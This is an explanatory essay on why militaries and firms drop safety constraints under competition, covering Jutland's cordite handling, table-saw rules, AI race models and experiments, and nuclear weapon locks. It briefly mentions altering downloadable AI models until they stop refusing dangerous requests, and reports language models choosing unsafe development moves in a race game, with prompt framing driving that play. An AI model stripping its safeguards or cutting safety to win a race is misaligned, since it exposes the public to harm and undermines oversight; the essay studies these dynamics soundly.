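# When militaries and firms treat safety constraints as a competitive weakness

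## What it means for a safety constraint to be a competitive weakness

Armed forces and companies sometimes refuse, switch off or remove a safety feature because they think it puts them at a disadvantage to a rival, such as in speed, range, sales or freedom to act. The Royal Navy's battlecruisers at the Battle of Jutland are a well-documented case. On 31 May 1916, three of them, Indefatigable, Queen Mary and Invincible, blew up after a few German hits. Of the 3,326 men aboard, 17 survived, according to Naval Gazing's *There Seems To Be Something Wrong With Our Bloody Ships Today* (2018).

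The British battlecruisers had doors and sealed metal cases that could keep a fire in a gun turret from reaching the magazine below, where cordite, the propellant, was stored. Crews left the doors open and stacked bags of cordite outside the magazine to fire faster. Jutland 1916's *Battleship Design and Anti Flash* blames a British "obsession with speed of gunnery". Vice-Admiral David Beatty, who commanded the battlecruisers, had concluded from the earlier Battle of Dogger Bank that his ships had fired too slowly to destroy the enemy.

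The precautions did not have to slow the rate of fire. On Beatty's flagship, Lion, Chief Gunner Alexander Grant brought back the old magazine rules and drilled his crews until they could follow every precaution and still send up cordite faster than the guns could fire it. A shell hit one of Lion's turrets too, and burning charges killed more than sixty men, but the crew had flooded the magazine and the ship survived. According to *The Autobiography of Chief Gunner Alexander Grant* (2024), nobody imposed Grant's system on the other ships before the battle.

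Historians argued over the cause for decades. Beatty and his commander-in-chief preferred to blame thin armour. British cordite also caught fire far more easily than German propellant, so the way it was handled may not have been the only cause. But *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises the historian Nicholas Lambert as concluding in 1998 that the stacked cordite was to blame. Divers who inspected the wrecks found bags of cordite in the passageways below the guns.

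### The terms

A safety constraint is a device, rule, contract term or trained behaviour that limits what a system or its user can do, in order to prevent harm. Examples include the flash doors, the rules for handling cordite, a clause that forbids a customer to use software for surveillance, and the refusals that developers train into an AI model. The performance loss is whatever the constraint takes away in speed, range, output, sales or freedom of action. A constraint becomes a competitive weakness when the side that keeps it suffers that loss and a rival without it does not.

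People act on how much they believe a safety constraint reduces performance, even when the actual reduction is about zero, as it turned out to be on Lion. Leaders rarely state this belief in writing as bluntly as the US Department of War (2026), which told commanders that moving too slowly on military AI was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not quite do what people intend. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later US Navy strategy repeats this judgement.

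An interlock stops a machine or weapon from working until a safety condition is met. On factory machines the condition is usually a closed guard, according to the definition in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for such devices. Defeating a constraint means making it ineffective after installation, by removing it, switching it off or setting it so that it never acts. The standard's definition of defeat covers foreseeable bypasses by hand or with "readily available objects", including coins, keys, adhesive tape and string. ISO also devotes a clause to designing machines so that operators have less motive to bypass interlocks, on the view that they are more likely to do so when a machine is awkward to use safely.

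Verification is any way for an outsider to check that a constraint is present and working. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused. An inspector can step in before anyone gets hurt, but a court usually acts afterwards, so liability has to influence conduct through the expectation that a court will act.

### Four ways a constraint fails

A safety constraint can fail simply because nobody adopts it, and table saws come close to this. Since about 1999 there has been a workable design for a saw that senses a finger at the blade and reacts before the cut goes deep. In April 2003, people associated with SawStop, a company with patents on the technology, asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such protection on table saws. The commission proposed a rule in 2017 and again in 2023 that would limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres in a test probe approaching the blade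 at one metre per second. In *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), the commission expected the rule to prevent or lessen 49,176 injuries a year, for an annual net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. By then, only three companies had sold a saw with the technology. The commission withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

Other constraints are in place but do nothing. For example, a worker may tape down the switch that senses an open guard. A launch code protects little if the whole crew knows it, as with the row of zeros that the US Air Force reportedly chose for its Minuteman missiles. Sometimes the manufacturer builds in a way to defeat the constraint. US vehicle rules, in eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*, define a "defeat device" as a control that makes the emission system less effective under reasonably expected conditions,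 with some exceptions.

A third possibility is to remove the constraint. Someone can alter a downloadable AI model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, or a customer can get a supplier to strike a usage limit from a contract. ISO treats unscrewing a switch as a form of defeat, like taping it, but the difference matters to an inspector, who will notice a missing switch while walking round the factory and may well miss a taped one. In software, an inspector can't see either a removed constraint or a bypassed one without running a test.

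Other constraints survive on paper while practice drifts away from them, as the cordite rules did. When Grant joined Lion, he only had to enforce the rules the navy already had. Written regulations are easy to keep in order, so an outsider who reads only those will find nothing wrong.

Some real cases are hard to classify. According to *Naval Gazing*, the British removed most of the flash doors before Jutland, but according to *Jutland 1916*, crews left them open. An inspector in harbour would have noticed missing doors, but he would have had to stand below the turret during gunnery practice to catch open ones.

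### A worked example

Suppose a firm gains 4 units by disabling a safety device, which raises the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost 1,000 units in total. The firm would bear 300 of these, for example through damage to its plant and some compensation, and injured workers, neighbours and taxpayers would bear the other 700. The firm's expected cost is 0.01 × 300 = 3, which is less than 4, so it disables the device and comes out 1 unit ahead. The firm has calculated correctly, but the expected cost to everyone is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so its decision leaves other people 7 units worse off on average.

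If a change in the law raises the firm's share of the loss to 500, its expected cost rises to 5 and it keeps the device. Cost and gain would be equal at a share of 400. If a rival then disables its own device and cuts its prices, the firm will lose customers unless it does the same. The gain from disabling rises to 6, above the expected cost, so the firm disables the device. The machine is as dangerous as before, and the extra 2 units of gain are mostly business that one firm would keep from the other, so they benefit society little.

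An inspector can reverse the decision once more. If the firm faces a 50% chance that somebody catches it and fines it 4 units, the expected fine is 2, the gain shrinks from 6 to 4, and the device comes back. Here even a modest inspectorate would do, since any chance of detection above 25% is enough. In general the firm keeps the device when

p × L + q × F > G

where p is the added chance of an accident, L the firm's share of the loss, q the chance of detection, F the fine and G the gain from disabling.

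The arithmetic omits several things. A firm worth 350 units cannot pay 500, so its expected cost is at most 3.5 whatever the law demands, and it disables the device for a gain of 4. Managers also have to guess p, and rare accidents give them little experience to guess from. If they put the added risk at half a percentage point, they will treat a liability of 500 as an expected cost of only 2.5. At Jutland, the officers seem to have misjudged G as well, since they saw a gain in rate of fire that Grant's drill suggests did not exist. The example also treats the rival's conduct as fixed, whereas in formal race models each side chooses based on what it expects the other to do.

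### What it takes for a constraint to hold

A safety constraint holds when somebody has installed it, it works, people use it, and its owner keeps it after a rival has dropped its own. Claims of success often cover only some of these conditions. For example, the Power Tool Institute, the American manufacturers' trade group, estimated that 80% of the bench saws sold in 2017 came with a modern blade guard, compared with 25% of the large cabinet saws. These sales figures measure installation, but they don't show how many owners leave the guard on.

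Lion meets the standard better than most cases because Grant kept to full procedure while other ships in the same fleet did not. Jutland 1916 reports that he did so "against considerable opposition". The hardest part to observe is how an organization behaves after a rival drops a constraint, and many constraints look sturdy only because no competitor has yet dropped the equivalent.

### When resistance is reasonable

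People who resist a constraint are sometimes right. The device in the worked example was worth keeping because the expected harm to everyone, 10, exceeded the gain of 4. If the accident had caused 200 units of harm in total, the expected harm would have been 2, and keeping the device would have wasted 2 units.

A safeguard can also do harm by acting at the wrong moment. Flooding a magazine stops a fire from setting it off, but a flooded magazine cannot supply its guns. At Dogger Bank, the magazine of Lion's A turret flooded by accident during the battle. On one historian's account, the ship afterwards required confirmation of any order to flood. The reason for this was sound, but it made the safeguard slower.

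Some constraints may protect nobody. The voluntary standard for American table saws has required modern guards since 2010, yet CPSC found no sign that blade injuries had fallen through 2021. The guards may still help. A study of injuries in 2017 found tentative evidence of a lower risk on saws with the newer guard, and cabinet saws last more than twenty years on average, so older saws still in use could be hiding a benefit. But a manufacturer who doubts that a compulsory guard is worth its price has data to support that doubt.

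The harder cases are constraints that protect people and also hamper a competitor, such as CPSC's proposed rule on finger-sensing table saws. In a statement attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023), Commissioner Peter Feldman objected that the petitioner held more than 100 related patents and that the rule could create a monopoly. The worry had some basis, because in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing a saw with its own finger-sensing system after SawStop complained of patent infringement. Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* adds that the rule would more than double the cost of saws and might put small manufacturers out of business.

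Commissioner Richard Trumka suggested another motive, writing that the manufacturers appeared to fear that selling a safer saw would invite lawsuits over injuries on their other models. If so, liability discouraged adoption, the opposite of its effect in the worked example. But Trumka was inferring this motive and produced no company document to support it. He also pointed out that the estimate of benefits already assumed trouble with patent licences.

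Feldman, by then acting chairman, announced the withdrawal in August 2025. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* quotes him as giving up rules that "impose unnecessary costs" or reduce competition. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, had also recommended rolling the standard back. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* describes the National Consumers League's protests against that recommendation. None of this refutes the injury figures. A rule can save thousands of fingers and also give one company control of a market, a problem to address before the mandate by settling who may use the patents and on what terms. Feldman's better point, made in 2023, was that the commission did not know the answers to those patent questions.

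### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use a mathematical model to prove that competitors will cut safety under stated assumptions, and to find which assumption the result depends on. The model doesn't show whether generals or managers resemble its players, and experiments with volunteers test this only for small stakes. Archives are better evidence of motive because they hold what officials wrote for each other, but governments choose what to release. Memoirs fill some of the gaps, though they tend to favour the writer. Much of what historians know about Lion's magazines comes from Grant's memoir.

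Accident investigators can establish that a particular door was open. But because they only go where accidents have happened, they learn little about the machines that run for years with a taped switch and hurt nobody. Surveys can cover those machines, but only by asking people to admit that they break the rules.

Treaty talks and published strategies record the positions governments want others to hear, which may differ from what their forces do. Contracts and court rulings are firm evidence of what the parties agreed or a judge ordered, but weak evidence of whether anyone complied. Researchers can count altered AI models and estimate how often people download them, but they cannot determine from those figures how much harm follows. Studies of auditing and liability come closest to showing cause and effect, since the best of them compare firms under one rule with similar firms under another.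 These studies cover particular industries and countries, so applying their results to a missile crew or an AI laboratory requires a separate argument.

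## Mathematical models of safety races and the experiments that test them

In a race model, unlike the worked example above, each rival takes the others' choices into account when choosing its own level of safety. Researchers usually solve such a model by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor can gain by changing its own choice alone. Most recent race models are about companies or countries developing AI, but very little of the algebra is specific to AI, and much of it would apply about as well to rival battlecruiser captains.

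### Capability, caution and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a given increase in safety sets every team back by the same amount. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

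A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the strongest leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader picks safety s, the runner-up can win only by dropping to just below s − Δ, and its system would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. Losing is worth s × (1 − e) to it, because the leader's system works with probability s. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as

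s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e. The leader can afford that much safety and no more. Its safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. To win, the runner-up would have to lower its safety to 0.2. Winning would then be worth 0.2 to it, no more than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets from losing. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win at just under 0.3, while losing would be worth only 0.25, so it would cut its safety and overtake. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the same lead would allow total safety.

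Suppose instead that n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, ability matters much more than cutting corners. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the reduction only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ / (e × n), again capped at 1.

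The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability. For μ = 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the danger because it narrows the average gap between the two strongest, and the leader chooses less safety when its lead is smaller. That gap is μ / (n + 1), which here falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. Knowing how the teams' capabilities compare also raises the danger, because two teams that find themselves almost level know that a small cut in safety will decide the race, while a team without that information can only hope it will. Finding out that the leader is far ahead lowers the danger, but not enough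 on average to offset the near ties, partly because safety can't rise above 1.

Adding teams sometimes makes a race safer, and so does letting teams know each other's capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%. When both enmity and μ are low, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with full knowledge and 78% with private knowledge.

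Each team in this model chooses once and cannot react afterward. This matters a good deal for the result about knowledge, because a team that learns its rival is cutting corners can use that information only to cut corners too.

### When rivals can watch and respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can see each other's speed and change their own at any moment. Speed ranges from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances on its own at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. A disaster is impossible while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the level of safety knowledge. Once its capability passes that level, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate, β.

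In the simplest case, the disaster rate above the safety line is a constant, λ. Each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both firms race than when both stay on the line. If λ is smaller than this difference, racing gives each firm a higher payoff than joint restraint. Since either firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff, no equilibrium keeps both firms on the safety line permanently.

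A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps growing at its expense. If λ exceeds that amount, a firm on the safety line will slow down for a while even against a rival that always races, so both firms racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two boundaries, racing and restraint (which the paper calls pacing) are both equilibria. When the disaster rate varies, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the constant rate that would make racing from the safety line equally profitable.

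In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The disaster rate is equivalent to 0.9. Per unit of initial profit, two firms that start level on the safety line each earn 0.40 if both keep to it and 0.345 if both race, so both would rather pace. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only 0.340, so it races as well. Two pairs of rivals with the same technology and the same dangers could therefore settle into opposite habits without either pair making a mistake.

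Restraint can last under a wider range of conditions when safety research is faster, the disaster rate is higher or firms are more patient. If capabilities are already far past the safety line, the leader may prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth while the danger persists anyway.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's newest capability stays hidden from its rival for a fixed time, as when an AI company uses a model internally before releasing it. A firm that cheats can now build a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before its rival responds. Restraint fails at any delay when the danger is low, survives any delay when the danger is high, and in between survives only up to a maximum delay. For a constant disaster rate of 0.9 and the other values as above, that maximum is about 0.61, where one unit of time is how long a racing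 firm takes to gain one unit of capability. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company.

Transparency is mostly dangerous in the 2013 model, where each side chooses once and uses what it knows about its rival to judge how much safety to sacrifice. It helps in the 2026 model because each side can retaliate if the other cheats, and that prospect deters cheating by making it unprofitable. Which model fits a case depends on whether there is time to retaliate. A navy can answer a rival's new gunnery practice within months, but a team that learns of its rival's lead a week before the finish has no time to retaliate.

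### Getting caught and having to pay

The Anh Han and colleagues' 2020 model of an idealised AI race includes a chance that unsafe conduct is discovered. The size of the penalty is then crucial, as payoffs that Han later used in an experiment illustrate. Against a safe rival, a firm earns 2.4 in a round by acting unsafely and 1 by acting safely. If discovery wipes out the round's earnings, acting unsafely earns less on average than acting safely once the chance of discovery exceeds 1 − 1/2.4, or about 58%. However, the race also ends with a prize of 100, which tied firms split, and a single unsafe round can turn a tie into a win worth 50 more. Unless a discovered firm also loses its progress or its prize, even certain discovery may not deter it.

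Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers whether the sheer scale of a disaster can deter anyone. Two players each decide when to deploy a powerful AI system. The first to deploy pays a cost, I, and gains V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't safe, both players lose D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

first player: πV − (1 − π)D − I

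other player: −(1 − π)D

A player prefers to go first when the upper line exceeds the lower one. The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, leaving πV > I.

If I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.8, a player will deploy once V reaches 12.5. Deployment makes sense only above 37.5 if the player counts its own expected loss from a disaster, and only above 62.5 if it counts both players' losses. Tan calls the span from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region" because a player there deploys at an expected loss to itself. Doubling D to 200 raises the region's upper end to 62.5 but leaves the trigger at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the range of V in which players race into an expected loss.

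A player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it puts the rival's chance of a safe result at 0.7 instead of 0.8, going first seems to avert an expected loss of 10. That fully offsets what it would lose by deploying, so it will deploy for any positive V. The people most worried about disaster may therefore be the most eager to go first.

These results assume that a player who holds back faces the same risk of disaster, because the other player will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a player who holds fire survives and the trigger does rise with D. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whom Tan discusses, also find that mutual restraint can be stable before a race begins if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also share any disaster, but that prospect restrains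 them because slowing down can keep the danger from arising. Tan's result depends mainly on the belief that a rival will certainly proceed, and players could hold that belief because of faulty intelligence.

Liability makes a disaster worse for the player who deployed than for its rival, because only the deployer has to pay. With an extra charge of K after a disaster, the trigger becomes (I + (1 − π)K) / π. In the example, K = 200 raises the trigger from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which deployment benefits the two players together. In general, the necessary charge is 2D, the loss to both players. The charge doesn't stop a player from deploying at a loss to itself, though. At the new trigger, the first player still expects to lose 20, the same as if it had let the rival go first.

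Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe and treats the result as a reason to raise charges toward that level. In the example, even a charge of 50 would double the trigger to 25. For practical use, Tan proposes that a developer deposit money beforehand and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. A deposit of 40 would raise the trigger to 62.5 in the example, because an uncertified deployer would lose it for certain rather than only in the 20% of cases that end in disaster. That deposit is a fifth of the liability the formula requires, but the scheme depends entirely on the quality of the certificate.

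Sharing the prize makes losing less bad. If the loser were guaranteed 40% of the gains in the example, the trigger would also be 62.5. Tan favours combining this with liability, but warns that monitoring can have opposite effects. A leader who sees that its rival is far behind has time to be careful, while a laggard who sees that its rival has nearly finished may deploy something unsafe out of desperation.

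### When competition raises safety spending

The models so far assume that safety slows a competitor down. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a market in which safety saves money. A provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model's mistakes, for example bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, damage the firms' reputations or lead to penalties. More training on safety data reduces these mistakes. The provider first invests in safety, then bargains with each firm over fees. The firms then decide how much further safety training to pay for, and finally how much to produce.

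A firm that makes fewer costly mistakes can serve customers more cheaply and takes some business from its rivals. Suppose two firms sell partial substitutes, and each has a cost of 0.5 per unit, including accidents, and a profit of 40. (These numbers come from putting sample values into Tsoy's profit formula, with a substitutability of 0.5 and a market of 1,000 consumers.) If one firm cuts its cost to 0.4 through safer service, its profit rises to about 64 and its rival's falls to about 35. The firm would pay up to 24 for the improvement, although the industry gains only 19. Competition therefore leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit.

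The provider, by contrast, may invest too little in safety, because its safety work benefits every firm that uses the model but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard raises investment at either level. A strict standard also lowers profits, which might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

The result covers small, frequent errors whose losses fall on the firm that made them, and the paper explicitly excludes catastrophes. It also assumes that extra safety data never makes the trained model less useful. Under those conditions, a safety constraint isn't a competitive weakness. The mathematical model does show that a supplier still has a motive to economise on safety if its customers take the blame.

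### People playing the race

Experiments can show whether people respond to these incentives as the models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. About 44% of them were South African and 11% were Polish, and the average age was 28.5.

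Each player ran a company in a technology race against one other player. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe simultaneously, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The instructions wrongly gave the average as ten. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

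Acting unsafely also increased a player's risk of losing everything at the end. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Only winners and tied players faced it, so losers kept their round earnings however often they had chosen Unsafe.

The expected payoffs of a player who always does the same thing are easy to calculate over nine rounds. With p as the maximum risk:

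| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | (1 − p) × (100 + 9 × 2.4) = (1 − p) × 121.6 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | (1 − p) × (50 + 9 × 2) = (1 − p) × 68 |

Against a safe rival, safety becomes the better choice once (1 − p) × 121.6 falls to 59, at p = 0.515. Against an unsafe rival, it becomes the better choice only once (1 − p) × 68 falls to 5.4, at p = 0.921. Below 0.515 the only equilibrium is for both rivals to be unsafe, above 0.921 the only equilibrium is for both to be safe, and in between either equilibrium is possible. Fudenberg and Koh find the same three-part pattern with quite different mathematics.

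Those thresholds hold only if players must stick to one choice throughout the game. When Fernández Domingos and Han also allow strategies that copy the rival's last move, always being safe is never an equilibrium in any of the three groups. A player can choose Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead for the rest of the game and win at little risk. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival. A player who does this against a reckless opponent stays half a step behind, and the winner bears the risk of ruin.

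The experiment's two main predictions, registered before data collection, both failed. The first was that people would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the rates of unsafe choices from the second round on were 56.4% and 55.8%. The second was that a player's taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, would predict unsafe play, and it didn't. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the others. The similar results at 60% and 90% are perhaps less surprising than they look, since both values lie between 51.5% and 92.1%, the range where either safe or unsafe play can sustain itself.

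The rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's choice. When a player had just acted safely and the race was about level, an unsafe move by the rival was associated with roughly 80% higher odds of an unsafe reply. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, but it held in every version of the study's main regression.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of switching to unsafe play. The p-value, the probability of a pattern this strong arising by chance, was 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. It rose to 0.113 when the player's first-round choice was left out of the calculation. Players who had just acted unsafely showed no such pattern and, if anything, were more reckless when ahead. Falling behind may make careful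 players careless, but the experiment doesn't seem to establish this.

A more basic limitation is that every participant had a rival, so the study can't show that competition itself made anyone less safe. Showing that would require a group that faced the same risks and speeds without a rival.

### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the same game with AI language models as the players. Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors, so the study isn't an independent replication. The main comparison is between 340 human players and 60 runs of each of seven models, most of them small, cheap versions.

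Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano close to the human average at 54%. Patterns of play also differed greatly, which the averages don't show. The researchers could sort 87% of the runs, human and machine, into eleven typical sequences of moves and positions. People used all eleven, while every run by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two.

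The models also reacted to different things. Gemini-3-Flash was unsafe in every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in 54% of rounds when it was 90%, while GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 12% to 15% of rounds at every risk level. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, but it had almost no predictive value for GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano.

The prompt's wording mattered at least as much as the rules. Describing the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to unsafe play.

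It's also doubtful that language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested one model in detail, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. In another test, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game then affected the model's play when P meant "safe" but not when Q did.

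Small trials with three to five players did not clearly show that more competitors mean more danger. GPT-5-nano's unsafe rate went from 16% with three players to 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 83% and 87%. Changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so these figures can't isolate the effect of adding competitors. The study is more informative about using language models as experimental subjects than about how a company that builds or uses them would behave in a race.

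### What the games leave out

The players in these games know exactly how much speed they lose by being cautious, because they read in the instructions that unsafe development is one and a half times as fast. Beatty's crews had no such figure, and none of the models lets competitors discover, as Grant did, that caution need not slow them down. The models leave out what may be one of the most common situations in practice, in which competitors sacrifice safety for an advantage that doesn't exist.

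The models also treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. In a real navy or company, one person sets the rule and another works under it, and the constraint can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. A model where "the team" picks a number between 0 and 1 leaves out the chief gunner who insists on the rules against the habits of the fleet.

The models and experiments mostly leave out harm to outsiders. A setback in the human experiment ruined only the player who suffered it, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier to sustain if they counted some of society's losses. Participants in the experiment also couldn't talk, make promises or sign an agreement, and they played for a few pounds.

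The quantities that decide the outcome, such as the enmity between two laboratories or the rate at which safety research advances, are also hard to measure, so a calculated threshold of 0.515 or 0.61 has no use as a forecast. The models are better for predicting which way behaviour should shift when something observable changes, such as the size of a lead, the delay before a rival notices, or who pays for an accident.

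### Predictions that real cases can test

- Close rivals should give up more safety than distant ones. A leader with a wide and well-known lead that drops its constraints anyway would count against this.
- When one side visibly drops a constraint, the other should follow soon afterwards, even if its own danger hasn't changed.
- Restraint should last longer where each side can quickly see what the other is doing and has time to respond. Where a race is nearly over, the same information could speed it up.
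- A danger that both sides share should restrain them only if they believe that holding back reduces it. An actor convinced that its rival will go ahead regardless should pay little attention to the size of the disaster.
- A penalty that falls on the party that drops the constraint should change conduct more than a general warning does, provided that it is large compared with the prize and the party can actually pay it.
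- Firms should compete to be safer where accidents quickly cost them customers or money. The weak point should be the supplier further up the chain whose customers bear those costs.

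## Nuclear weapon locks and safer explosives: what the archives show

Governments demand that a nuclear weapon always work when the proper authority orders its use and never go off by accident or on anyone else's order. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this the "always-never dilemma", because many measures that serve one demand make the other harder to meet. For example, a coded lock stops a crew from firing without permission, but it also stops a crew that has permission if the code fails to arrive.

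Armed forces have reasons to worry more about weapons failing to fire when needed than about unauthorised launches. American planners in the Cold War feared a surprise attack that would kill the president or cut communications before any order went out. Missiles that needed a code from Washington would then have been useless, and an enemy who knew this would have had another reason to strike Washington first. A force that can't fire may lose the war, and a commander who trusts the crews may think an unauthorised launch unlikely.

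President Dwight Eisenhower authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if there was no time to reach the president. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders had such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. A commander with this authority must have everything needed to give a valid launch order, so a lock that only Washington can open would make the authority unusable when Washington can't be reached in time.

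This ranking is open to dispute even on military grounds. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear escalation more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's red lines.

On paper, the American standards for "never" are stricter than those for "always". Stevens (2001) recounts the history in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, written after a career in weapon safety at Sandia, which designs the electrical systems of American warheads. Designers of the first bombs aimed for at most one dud in 50,000 uses, and a committee later relaxed this to about one in 100. The Defense Department's 1968 standard allows a one-in-a-million chance of a premature nuclear explosion in an accident, and one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in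 normal conditions. These rates measure different things, so the comparison is inexact. In practice, about half the stockpile still fell short of the 1968 standard in 1990.

### Locks for the weapons in Europe

The first permissive action links (PALs), locks that keep a weapon from being armed without a code from higher authority, grew out of concern about American weapons at allied bases. Members of the congressional committee on atomic energy toured NATO sites in December 1960, with the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew as their scientific adviser. Sandia engineers had recently shown Agnew a switch that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses. They had designed it to prevent accidents with demolition charges, which, unlike bombs and missiles, have no fall or flight for a sensor to detect. Agnew realised that the switch could also control who used a weapon.

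Three high-level committees then studied the idea, and Stevens reports that some of the studies did not favour locks, on the view that guarding the weapons was enough. The armed services also insisted on changing the device's name from "prescribed action link", as its designers had called it, to "permissive action link". Stevens connects the change to a continuing argument between civilians and the military over control.

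On 6 June 1962, President John F. Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, requiring permissive action links (PALs) on all American nuclear weapons deployed in support of NATO. He also ordered the laboratories to develop better PALs, and the Atomic Energy Commission received an extra $23 million for that work. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a March 1963 paper that gave the project the highest national priority.

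The order did not cover the bombers and missiles that Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept ready in the United States for a war with the Soviet Union. Kennedy therefore required locks where the main fear was that the wrong people would get a weapon, and exempted the forces for which a delay seemed most dangerous.

The locks did have practical drawbacks. The batteries and chargers for the early PALs became unreliable. Two Sandia engineers who went to Europe to help met strong resentment among the troops, but according to Stevens, they eased some of it by fixing hardware and procedures on the spot.

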